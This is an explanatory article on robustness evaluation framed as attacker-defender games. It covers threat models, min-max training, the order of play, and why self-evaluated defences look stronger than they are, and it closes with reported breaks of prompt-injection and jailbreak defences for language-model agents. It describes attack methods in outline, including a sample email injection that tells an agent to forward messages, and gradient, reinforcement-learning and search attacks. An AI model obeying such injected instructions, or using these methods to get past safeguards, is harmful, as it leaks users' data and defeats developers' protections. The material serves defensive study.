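# Attacker-defender games in robustness evaluation, and how the number and diversity of participants affect the result

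## What is a robustness evaluation, and who are the attacker and the defender?

A robustness evaluation measures how well a machine-learning system holds up when someone tries to make it fail. The attacker is the person, team or program that searches for inputs that cause a failure. The defender is the person or team that builds or protects the system. Some early results in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies this contest, came from work on spam filters. In 2004, researchers showed that a sender could alter an email to get it past a simple filter. In 2013, two groups independently found an efficient way to fool neural networks by altering their inputs, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a terminology report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The field now also covers chatbots and AI agents.

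### Ordinary testing and testing against an opponent

In ordinary testing, a developer trains a system on one part of a collection of data and counts its errors on the rest. Both parts come from the same source, so the error rate on the test data is a fair estimate of the error rate on similar data in future. That no longer holds when an attacker picks the inputs. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) points out that the defender then faces inputs from an unknown distribution, and that good results against attacks prepared in advance are little evidence of how the system will perform against an unanticipated kind of attack.

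Random testing can miss rare failures that an attacker could find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) considers a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing the failure, so random testing can hardly distinguish this system from one that never fails. But if the system's behaviour gives clues to where the failure is, an attacker can follow them, and the failure's rarity gives little protection. Some researchers therefore run adversarial tests even with no real attacker in mind. If a capable attacker who is trying hard cannot make the system fail, bad luck probably won't either.

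Road signs are the usual image example. A car's camera photographs the signs, and a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into fixed categories, reads them. Researchers have made a classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, and Vassilev and colleagues list stop signs misread as speed-limit signs among the well-known cases. People looking at the altered sign still see a stop sign. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and an unaltered photograph is a clean example.

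In the AI-agent example, the attack uses text instead of a picture. An agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model selects, such as searching the web or sending mail. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the morning's email, and one message from a stranger contains instructions to forward certain emails to an outside address. If the agent forwards them, the attack has succeeded. Vassilev and colleagues describe this kind of attack and say it is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so anyone who controls the data can try to give the model instructions.

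An indirect prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, meant to divert it from its user's task. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to break its developer's rules, for instance by answering a dangerous request it would normally refuse. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), the two attacks usually harm different people. Jailbreaks tend to concern content that is harmful to the public, whereas prompt injections harm the particular user whose data is leaked or whose files are deleted. Red teaming is an organised attempt to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses, using either kind of attack.

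### The threat model

Nobody can defend a classifier against an attacker with unlimited powers, who could replace a photograph of a stop sign with a photograph of something else. An evaluation therefore needs a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and is trying to achieve. Carlini and colleagues regard the threat model as part of the defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

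The attacker may aim for any error or for one chosen error. In malware detection, most defenders care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. For images, the limit on what the attacker may change is often numerical. An altered image x′ is allowed only if its distance D(x, x′) from the original image x is at most some small number ε. Under one common measure, this means that no pixel may change by more than ε. Such a small change is meant to leave the picture's true content intact. For malware, the size of the change hardly matters as long as the altered program still does its damage. A threat model for the email agent might let the attacker write one incoming message of any length but not change the user's request.

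These rules apply to both sides. If a defender claims robustness only to changes below a certain size, an attacker who succeeds with a larger change has not disproved that claim, but has shown that the defence may be of limited use in practice.

An attacker with white-box access has full knowledge of the system's internals, while one with black-box access has only its outputs or less. Nasr and colleagues separate black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores for each possible output from those who see only the final text. Kurakin and colleagues also consider an attacker who can't query the system at all. That attacker has to build a substitute model, find attacks on it and hope they transfer, meaning that attacks found on one system also work on another. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of adversarial examples that transfer at anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending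 on the two models and the data.

*SoK* (Fenaux and Kerschbaum, 2024), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, uses a finer scheme that sorts the attacker's information into four kinds, concerning the model, its data, its training and its defence. Information about the model helps most. But attackers without it can make up for much of the disadvantage if they know enough about the training data or the training process, so "black-box" alone only loosely describes how hard the attacker's job was.

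Security researchers normally assume that the attacker knows the system's design, which is known as Kerckhoffs' principle. Carlini and colleagues let the defender keep some secrets if the defender can easily replace them and an attacker cannot work them out by querying the system. This allows random numbers drawn anew for every input, but not a fixed random number added to every output, because an attacker can recover the fixed number by subtraction.

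### Two scores and two kinds of attack

For classifiers, the usual score is robust accuracy, the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under attack. Evaluators report it next to accuracy on clean examples, because some defences increase robustness but cause more mistakes on ordinary inputs. When there are several attacks, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends taking the best attack for each image, then averaging across images. Suppose a classifier labels 100 images correctly, and two attacks each fool it on a different 30. Robust accuracy is 70% against either attack alone, but 40% when the best attack is used for each image, which is the relevant figure if the attacker is free to use both.

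For language models and agents, the usual score is the attack success rate, which is successful attacks divided by attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, warn that its meaning differs between studies and even within them. An attempt may be a single message to the model, or a whole harmful request that counts as a success if any of K tries succeeds. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that if tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. If p is 1%, the success rate is 1% with one try and about 60% with 90 tries, although the attack is the same.

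In the same paper, Nguyen and colleagues also tested a real model, sending 50 harmful requests in their original wording to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. When they sent each request once, none of three judging methods counted any answer as a success. When they sent each one 100 times, one of the methods, another language model following written criteria, counted at least one success for half of the requests. Some of the outputs were incoherent or off topic, and the model is old, so we can learn little about current systems from this result, but it does show how much repetition alone can change a score.

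Attacks may be static or adaptive. A static attack set is a fixed list of attacks, collected in advance and reused on every system. It takes little effort to run and tests every system in the same way, but it consists of attacks that worked on earlier systems. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or tunes the attack against the specific defence under test, after the defender has finished it.

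Nasr and colleagues compared static and adaptive attacks on two defences for AI agents. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Static attacks from a standard benchmark had success rates as low as 1%. An automated search that adapted its attacks to each defence succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

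### Why failed attacks prove little

Strictly speaking, a system is robust if no input the threat model allows will make it fail. A single successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but even after a thousand failed attacks, the next one may work. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no successful attack exists.

The same reasoning applies to scores. Let A be the set of attacks that the evaluators tried and A* the set of all attacks that the threat model allows. The classifier gets credit for a test input only if it withstands every attack in the set. Since A is part of A*, a classifier that withstands every attack in A* on a given input also withstands every attack in A, but the reverse need not hold. Robust accuracy measured with A is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and adding another attack can lower the measured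 figure or leave it unchanged but never raise it. An evaluator could close the gap by finding the worst allowed input for every test case, but this calculation is usually intractable, so evaluators use the best attacks they can find.

Attacks can also fail even when a model is not robust. Many attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, a calculation of how each pixel should change to push the classifier towards an error. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the errors, so these attacks fail and the defence looks strong. Researchers call this fault gradient masking. An attacker who knows about the masking can look for the same errors with repeated queries, or find them on a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the original.

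The upper bound holds only if the successes are real, because counting false successes makes a system look weaker than it is. In the experiments of Nguyen and colleagues, one attack, translation into less common languages, had a success rate of 96.0% under a crude judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under a language model that judged by written criteria. On one of the models, 31 of the 50 responses they examined had merely translated the request back into English.

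### Mathematical certificates

Evaluators can usually find only an upper bound on robustness, but for some systems a mathematical proof gives a lower bound by showing that no allowed change to a given input can alter the answer. If the proof is correct, robustness cannot fall below that level. In randomised smoothing, for example, the defender makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, and takes the classifier's most common label as the answer. A small change to the original image shifts the noisy copies only slightly, so it cannot change the answer if the most common label leads by a large enough margin. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the method works even for classifiers trained on large image collections, though it typically certifies only some of the test images and reduces accuracy somewhat.

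The guarantee also rules out adversarial examples only for the tested images and only within a given distance. Carlini and colleagues note that because it doesn't extend to other images, it is weaker than the proofs behind provably correct cryptography. It doesn't cover other types of change either. A slight rotation can alter many pixels at once, and a sticker can alter a few pixels a great deal, so either may exceed the certified distance while a person can still read the sign easily.

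Another obstacle is computation. Fenaux and Kerschbaum wrote in 2024 that provable defences increased the computation needed to run a model by several orders of magnitude, and judged them impractical. The email agent presents a more basic problem, because the attacker writes the entire message and there is no original from which to measure a small change. Vassilev and colleagues cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any probability of showing an unwanted behaviour, some prompt will trigger it. If that holds for deployed models, the practical question is how much work it takes to find the prompt.

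### The attackers as part of the measurement

When no certificate applies, a robustness score records the most damage that a particular group of attackers achieved. Vassilev and colleagues caution that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could find. The variety of attacks matters as well as the effort behind them. Carlini and colleagues advise against running several nearly identical attack algorithms, because this adds less than running one of them alongside a different kind of attack.

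How much effort an attacker should make depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with large computing resources because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how many resources it takes to break. A company whose likely opponents are casual fraudsters might reasonably ask about the resources instead. Kurakin and colleagues, who organised a contest between attacks and defences in 2017, see testing by independent teams with a reason to win as a middle course between a defender's own tests and a proof. A score means little without knowing who attacked, with what access and for how long. Two evaluations of the same unchanged system can give different figures because different people attacked it, even if neither evaluation contains an error.

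## How is robustness written as a game, and why does it matter who moves second?

In game theory, a game consists of players, the moves open to each, an order of play, and a payoff for every combination of moves. In a robustness evaluation, the defender chooses a system, and the attacker chooses how to alter the inputs within the limits set by the threat model. The order of play can change the score a great deal, even with the same systems and attacks.

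### From spam filters to the min-max objective

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) describes an early version of the game. The defender runs a spam filter. It gains from every correct label and loses from every wrong one, most of all from blocking a legitimate email. The attacker is a spammer who gains when spam gets through but loses something with each change to a message, so the spammer leaves a message alone when the loss from disguising it would exceed the gain.

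The defender first trains an ordinary filter on unaltered mail. The spammer then finds the smallest changes that get each message past this filter. Finally, the defender builds a new filter that allows for innocent-looking messages being disguised spam. In one test, on 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages, the spammer could add up to 20 words to each message. The ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages and all 481 of the altered ones, while the new filter missed 93 of the altered ones.

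That last figure depends on the order of play, because the new filter faced an attack designed against the old one. The defender also knew exactly how the spammer had chosen that attack. Dalvi and colleagues concede that real opponents are unlikely to know each other's costs and gains this well. When they let the two sides keep taking turns, the strategies never settled. Words that helped spam get through in one round became suspicious in the next. The spammer then dropped them, which made them useful again a round later.

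*Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models spam filtering as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before replying. The defender leads by choosing a filter and the spammer follows, because spammers can probe a filter before they send their mail. To solve the game, the defender works out the spammer's best reply to each possible filter, then chooses the filter that does best after that reply. If both sides moved at once, the defender could look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of moves from which neither side gains by changing its move alone. But this is safe only if the attacker also plays the equilibrium, there is just one equilibrium, and the attacker knows nothing about the filter, a condition that fails when spammers can probe it.

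Their game is also not zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, but a fraudster wants profit and doesn't care how many legitimate emails the filter blocks. Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on old mail from four collections and tested them on later mail. Counting only statistically significant differences, their best filter for a self-interested spammer beat the filter for a worst-case spammer 48 times and lost 9 times. Against a filter based on simultaneous moves, it won 16 times and lost 14, so the experiment supports dropping the zero-sum assumption much more than it supports making the moves sequential. The senders of the test mail were not responding to these filters, so the results show more about how well the filters coped with gradual changes in spam than about how they would perform against a spammer who had studied them.

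For image classifiers, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a zero-sum game in which the attacker moves second. The defender tries to solve

min over θ of E [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ to the image, chosen from the set Δ of changes that the threat model allows, for example all changes that shift no pixel by more than ε. (Mądry and colleagues call this set S, but S has another meaning below.) The defender controls θ, the numbers inside the classifier that training adjusts. The loss L measures how badly the classifier does on the altered image, and grows as the classifier gives less weight to the correct label. E is the average over all image-label pairs from the data source.

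The maximum is inside the brackets, so the attacker moves second, picking a separate δ for each image with θ already fixed. The defender moves first and looks for the θ that gives the lowest average loss after the attacker responds. If that loss is close to zero, almost no allowed change can fool the classifier.

The objective also describes a training method, called adversarial training. For each batch of training images, the defender runs an attack to find damaging changes, then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered images. Finding the worst change is usually impractical, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD). This attack takes small steps in the direction that increases the loss and, whenever it leaves the allowed set, returns to the nearest point inside. They started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that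 the final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that gradient-based attacks would not find much worse changes, though they accepted that isolated worse ones might exist.

Training against a weak attack produced a weak defence. When the allowed changes were large, networks trained against a one-step gradient attack learned to withstand that attack but had no robustness against the stronger PGD attack.

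### A game with two defences and two attacks

A small invented example shows how much the order of moves can matter. A defender has two defences and an attacker has two attacks, with these robust accuracies:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 90% | 20% |
| Defence 2 | 30% | 80% |

The numbers are accuracies, not losses, so the defender wants them high and the attacker wants them low. If the attacker moves second, it picks B against defence 1, leaving 20% accuracy, and A against defence 2, leaving 30%. The defender should therefore choose defence 2, which guarantees 30%. If the defender moves second, it answers A with defence 1, for 90%, and B with defence 2, for 80%. The attacker should therefore choose B, and the result is 80%.

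Nothing in the table has changed, yet the score has risen by 50 points. If r(d, a) is the robust accuracy of defence d under attack a, then for any table

max over d of min over a of r(d, a) ≤ min over a of max over d of r(d, a)

The left side is the result when the attacker moves second, and the right side is the result when the defender does. Moving second never hurts, because a player who has seen the opponent's move can ignore it.

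In this table no pair of moves is stable. The best reply to defence 1 is attack B, the best reply to attack B is defence 2, the best reply to defence 2 is attack A, and the best reply to attack A is defence 1 again. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) proved that no pair is stable in a general model of two-class classifiers either, provided the attacker incurs a small penalty for altering inputs. Such an attacker moves only the inputs close enough to the classifier's boundary to be pushed across it. The defender's best reply is to relabel the region where those inputs land, and then the old attack is no longer the best one. It follows that adversarial training can't produce a perfect defence in their model. It also follows that an attack designed to work on every classifier is always weaker than one tailored to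 the classifier at hand, which gives a theoretical reason to expect transferred attacks to understate the danger.

Static and adaptive attacks differ largely in who moves second. With a static attack set, the attacker moves first, choosing the attacks before seeing the defence. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) explains why this favours the defender. Any attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, so a defender can collect samples and train on them, or train a detector to recognise them. An attack that depends on the model has no fixed pattern to learn. The adaptive attackers in the experiments by Nasr and colleagues, described earlier, had this advantage because they moved second.

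The realistic order depends on the system. If a company releases a model's internals and cannot recall the copies, attackers move second and can take as long as they like. An email provider can change its filter after a new wave of spam, so it sometimes moves second, although the first messages of the wave have already arrived by then.

### Hidden random choice

In a third version of the game, the defender chooses a defence at random and the attacker cannot see the outcome before attacking. Suppose the defender uses defence 1 with probability p and defence 2 otherwise. Average accuracy is 90p + 30(1 − p) under attack A and 20p + 80(1 − p) under attack B. Both equal 55% when p is 5/12, so even an attacker who knows this probability can't push the average below 55%. The attacker can also hold the defender to 55%, whichever defence is in use, by choosing between A and B at random with equal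 probability. When both sides can choose at random, it doesn't matter which announces its probabilities first.

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to moves, and a mixed equilibrium is a pair of such strategies in which neither side gains by changing only its own. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with points on a line. Half the points are at 0 and belong to one class, while the other half are split equally between −1 and +1 and belong to the other class. The attacker may move any point by up to 1. The defender has two simple classifiers, one that labels points on the left correctly and one that labels points on the right correctly. Either one alone gets every point wrong under attack. If the defender tosses a coin between them for each input, the attacker must push the points at 0 either left or right, and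 either push works only half the time. The error rate falls from 100% to 75%. It goes no lower because the attacker can still move the outer points to 0, where both classifiers mislabel them.

Meunier and colleagues proved, under mild mathematical conditions, that the gap between the two orders of play closes when both sides can randomise. The attacker has an optimal mixed strategy, and the defender can get as close to optimal as desired. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023) extends the result to a slightly different version of the game, in which an exact mixed equilibrium exists. These theorems concern the best possible mixtures over all available classifiers and don't guarantee that a particular training method will find a good one.

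Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained one classifier by adversarial training and a second on images that fooled the first, then used the first with probability 80% and the second with 20%. The attacker knew these probabilities but not which classifier would handle a given image. Under a version of PGD adapted to the mixture, average accuracy was 55%, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone. Accuracy on clean images fell from 83% to 80%. But Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, argued that adapted PGD is a poor test of such mixtures, and reported that under a better attack the mixtures were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models.

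Even a sound mixture helps only if the defender keeps the draw hidden. If the attacker in the two-by-two game learns which defence is active before choosing an attack, accuracy is 20% in 5/12 of cases and 30% in the rest, or about 26% on average, which is worse than using defence 2 every time. A defender who draws once and deploys the chosen system for a year is in this position, because attackers can probe the system until they recognise it. The defender therefore has to draw again for each input. Carlini and colleagues allow the defender to keep such draws secret in an evaluation.

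Repeated attempts are another difficulty. Suppose an altered image fools defence 1 but not defence 2. One try succeeds with probability 5/12, but if the defence is drawn again for each try, at least one of five tries succeeds with probability 93%. The 55% figure is therefore relevant to an attacker who gets one try at each target, or who cares about the average over many targets. A bank that freezes an account after one suspicious payment may nearly meet those conditions, but a chatbot that lets users resend a request as often as they like does not.

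### What an evaluation measures

The game in the objective ranges over every attack that the threat model allows, but evaluators can only try some of them. Let S be the set of attacks they tried, called A in the previous section, and let r(a) be the robust accuracy of one fixed defence under attack a. The measured robustness is

R(S) = min over a in S of r(a)

This is the upper bound described earlier: as S grows, R(S) can only fall or stay level.

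The 2017 results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10 illustrate the formula. These figures are all for the same network, which had 87.3% accuracy on clean images. With only the one-step gradient attack in S, R(S) was 56.1%. Adding seven-step PGD reduced it to 50.0%, and adding twenty-step PGD reduced it to 45.8%. Another attack, which used a different loss function, left accuracy at 46.8% when used alone, so adding it to S did not lower the minimum. If S had contained only attacks found on a separately trained copy of the network, R(S) would have been 64.2%.

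In this formula the attacker uses one attack for all images. The stricter count described earlier uses the best attack for each image, so it can give a lower figure. It would be below 45.8% if the attack that left 46.8% fooled the model on some images where PGD failed. Some contests instead average over attacks, so a weak new attack can raise the score.

An incomplete S can also lead an evaluator to rank defences in the wrong order. In the two-by-two game, an evaluator who tries only attack A gives defence 1 a score of 90% and defence 2 a score of 30%, and recommends defence 1. Adding attack B changes the scores to 20% and 30%, which reverses the recommendation. A buyer who compares two products by their scores therefore has to consider that one score may be far more inflated than the other, because the attacks in S happened to work poorly against that product.

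Order of play also affects how to interpret R(S). If the evaluators collected the attacks before the developer finished the defence, the developer may have tuned the defence to resist them. The score then resembles the 80% that the defender gets by moving second, even if the system will later face attackers who move second. Two evaluations with the same number of attacks can differ in this way, so an evaluator needs to report both the number of attacks and when the attackers chose them.

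### Objections to the model

Gilmer and colleagues object that the usual rules match no real attacker. In much of the research on image classifiers up to 2018, the attacker receives a random image and may change it only so slightly that people won't notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for real attackers who work under these limits. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match wants to get past an automated copyright check, but has no reason to hide the changes from viewers. The viewers want the stream to get through and will accept a cropped picture or a film of a television screen. An attacker might also hide a command to a voice assistant in an innocent-sounding advertisement, but this case fits the limits only under further assumptions, for example that someone who might become suspicious is listening and that the device does not confirm the command aloud.

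"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" proposes several sets of rules based on what the attacker needs to preserve. The strictest requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original. Looser sets require only that the content survive, that the input look genuine, or that it contain some payload, such as working malware. The loosest lets the attacker submit anything. The paper asks researchers who claim to improve security for at least one convincing example of an attacker who would be bound by the rules they study.

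This criticism concerns the rules, not the idea of a game. Gilmer and colleagues describe their own alternatives as games, and they exempt some earlier work on spam, malware and network intrusion from the criticism. In the min-max objective, a researcher can replace Δ with a more realistic set, and Mądry and colleagues called for better measures of similarity between images. Adapting the computation is harder, because PGD needs a precise boundary to return to, and nobody has an exact formula for all the altered versions of a boxing broadcast that a subscriber would still watch. Under such rules, evaluators may have to let people attempt the attack and have other people judge the result.

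In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection, to the zero-sum assumption. They point out that both sides care about errors, while adversarial training uses the loss L as a substitute. This is reasonable for the defender, because a low enough loss rules out an error, but not for the attacker, because a high loss does not guarantee one. Suppose an image has three possible labels. One change to the image leads the classifier to give 40% probability to the correct label and 30% to each of the others. Another leads it to give 45% to the correct label and 55% to a single wrong one. The usual loss, the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability, is 0.92 for the first change and 0.80 for the second. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks the first, and the classifier still gives the right answer,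 although the second change would have caused an error. Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker instead maximise the lead of a wrong label over the right one, while the defender still minimises the loss.

Brückner and Scheffer rejected the zero-sum model for a different reason. Real attackers have their own goals, and a defender who prepares for pure malice may be too pessimistic. Both arguments mainly concern how to build a defence. An evaluator can count errors directly instead of using the loss. And if the worst allowed attack leaves 45% accuracy, an attacker who is after money can't push it lower under the same rules. The worst-case score is therefore still a valid lower bound on accuracy, though a company whose attackers are all fraudsters may reasonably want to know what they are likely to do.

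*Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) raises an objection that is harder to answer, because it concerns attackers who ignore the agreed set of attacks. In the standard game, as the paper describes it, the defender knows the set in advance and chooses a training method, and the attacker then chooses a procedure within the same set. The defender trains and deploys the model, and wins if errors stay below one threshold under attack and below another on clean inputs. A real attacker can use a type of change outside the set, such as a shift in colours or simulated weather. According to Dai and colleagues, when researchers tested image defences against a wide range of attacks, the best one had only 3.3% robust accuracy against the attack that damaged it most.

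Dai and colleagues model the attacker's knowledge as a set that grows with time, since an attacker who has discovered a new type of attack does not forget it. The set of attacks that matter therefore keeps growing after the evaluation ends, and the robustness of an unchanged system can only fall or stay level. They conclude that defenders should also aim for resilience, the ability to update a deployed model quickly when a new attack appears. The updated model has to withstand both new and old attacks and stay accurate on clean inputs. Until the update arrives, the existing model should offer at least some protection.

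Resilience gives the defender another move, but it doesn't help the people harmed before the update. The defender also has to notice the attack, which is easier with a flood of spam than with a single email that gets an agent to leak a file. The updated model is a new defence whose measured robustness may be higher or lower, so evaluators have to run the old attacks again. For example, each update to Dalvi and colleagues' spam filters blocked the spammer's latest trick but, a round later, made an earlier one work again.

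## Why do defences look stronger when their own authors test them?

New defences usually come with a robustness evaluation by the people who invented them. The same team is then both attacker and defender, and it gains more when the attack fails, because a defence that its own inventors have broken rarely becomes a paper or a product.

A team can overestimate the robustness of its own defence even when it wants an honest answer, because it repairs the defence after each successful attack and can stop and write up the result when an attack fails. The set S of attacks in the published evaluation then consists largely of attacks that the final version withstands, and the measured robustness, R(S), is high partly because the team kept working until it was. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* recommends finishing with a new adaptive attack on the completed defence and compares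 this to the final check of a model on its test data.

Teams also tend to test a defence against the attacks they had in mind when they designed it. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages from a document before a language model uses it. The paper tests the filter against an attacker who knew the algorithm and its settings and planted two on-topic passages at opposite ends of the document. The attack succeeded 4.76% of the time on one document collection and 23.20% on another. This is a more demanding test than a static attack set, but the people who built the filter also chose the attack, and an outsider might try something different. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) states, as an informal theorem, that for any given attack someone can build a defence that stops it and still isn't robust.

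Nasr and colleagues advise inventors to spend time trying to break their own defence by hand, because inventors are often in the best position to find its weaknesses. However, it is difficult to know when to stop trying.

### Image defences from 2017 to 2020

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from the first seven papers to propose them. Such detectors try to flag adversarial examples so that the classifier can reject them. Some of the original evaluations had used older, weaker attacks. Six detectors were much less effective than people had believed against a stronger attack, even though it was not designed to evade detection. Attacks tailored to each detector got past all ten. Five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as handwritten digits.

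One of the ten defences runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flags an image if the answers vary. Carlini and Wagner's first tailored attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. A team testing its own detector might have stopped and reported a success. Carlini and Wagner found that their attack was optimising a badly scaled objective and replaced it. The new attack fooled the detector 98% of the time. On colour photographs it needed changes about five times as large as before, though still invisible to people, so they called this defence the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken".

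They had to rebuild seven of the ten detectors because the original authors had not released their code. This is a weakness of outside tests, since a rebuilt defence may differ from the original in ways that affect the result.

*Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports adaptive attacks on several combinations of weak defences, and no combination was much harder to defeat than its individual parts.

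The next year, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covered nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. New attacks broke six completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They dismissed a stronger attack, one that would have accounted for many more of the random choices, as "computationally impossible". The outside team averaged over the random choices, and accuracy fell to 0%.

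The other two defences performed as well as their authors had claimed, which shows that authors can evaluate their own work accurately. Both used forms of adversarial training. One was the method of Mądry and colleagues, who had already run the standard checks for gradient masking. The claim for the other held up partly because its authors had tested it with a strong attack and so claimed only about 16% accuracy.

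According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose thirteen defences, each based on a different idea, from three leading conferences and got past all of them, though they did not always reduce accuracy to zero. They reported the results for every defence they had initially chosen. Before publishing, they contacted all thirteen teams, and twelve replied and confirmed the results.

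Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defence to survive because its authors "seemed to have done everything right". The defence has a separate detector for each class of image and rejects an image unless the detector for the predicted class accepts it. The authors' own adaptive attack tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once, although fooling one was enough. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time, robust accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

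In another case, the original authors had written their own version of the standard PGD attack and left out a usual step. One variant of their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time, while another, normally about as strong, succeeded more than 32% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found the gap suspicious, read the code and discovered the missing step. They then built a different attack that reduced accuracy to 0%. A fault in an attack usually makes the defence look better, so the defence's inventors have less reason to look for it.

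Tramèr and colleagues found that the tools to test the thirteen defences properly already existed, and their attacks were consistently simpler than those in the original evaluations. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen, and copying an attack that had broken an earlier defence was a common mistake.

### Twelve defences for language models

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues argued that evaluation got worse when researchers turned from images to language models. Many teams reused fixed lists of old jailbreaks and prompt injections, or ran a general-purpose attack program without adapting it. Earlier in 2025, Zhan and colleagues had already bypassed all eight published defences they tested against indirect prompt injection, with success rates above 50%, according to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026).

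Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences of four kinds. Some add instructions or markers to the prompt, some train the model on examples of attacks, some use a separate detector to screen text, and some rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

The researchers used four families of attack. Gradient attacks calculate which pieces of text to replace. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for progress. In a search attack, one language model proposes texts, a second scores the results, and the first improves on the most promising texts. The fourth was human red teaming, in a contest where people beat every challenge. For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work.

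Most of the twelve defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of them. The success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. Attacks trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a defensive prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, two training-based defences. Data Sentinel tests for injections by asking a model to repeat a secret key. The attack evaded this test and made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's, with over 80% accuracy.

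Nasr and colleagues used search to attack the other seven defences on AgentDojo, a simulated workplace for AI agents, with several underlying models. The table gives attack success rates for two of them.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% |
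| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Each rate is the share of scenarios in which the attack succeeded. A scenario pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal, and the search could send 800 queries in each one. The static figure comes from a single attack template. The difference between the two rates therefore reflects both better-aimed attacks and many more tries.

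The rise in attack success against Spotlighting mentioned earlier, from about 1% to above 95%, also depends on the underlying model. The 1% comes from a test in which Spotlighting protected MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the static template, and the search succeeded 99% of the time on that combination. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the static attack already worked in 28% of scenarios. With GPT-5 Mini, the search succeeded in 47%, compared with 75% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness, which fits the Gemini figures better than the GPT-5 Mini ones. However, they ran the search only once per scenario and say that results vary a lot between runs, so the GPT-5 Mini test needs repeating even though the gap was 28 points.

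### The case against static attack sets

Nasr and colleagues argue that a good score on a static set of attacks is weak evidence of security. The sets are small, and many teams build their defences using similar attacks, so a defence may simply fit those examples. Real attacks will also differ from those in the set. Nasr and colleagues add that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

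Static attacks also become less useful as models improve. The static template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a defence that did nothing would still have scored 0% attack success on that model.

A static set can still expose a weak defence when an old, public attack gets through.

### Would other defences fail too?

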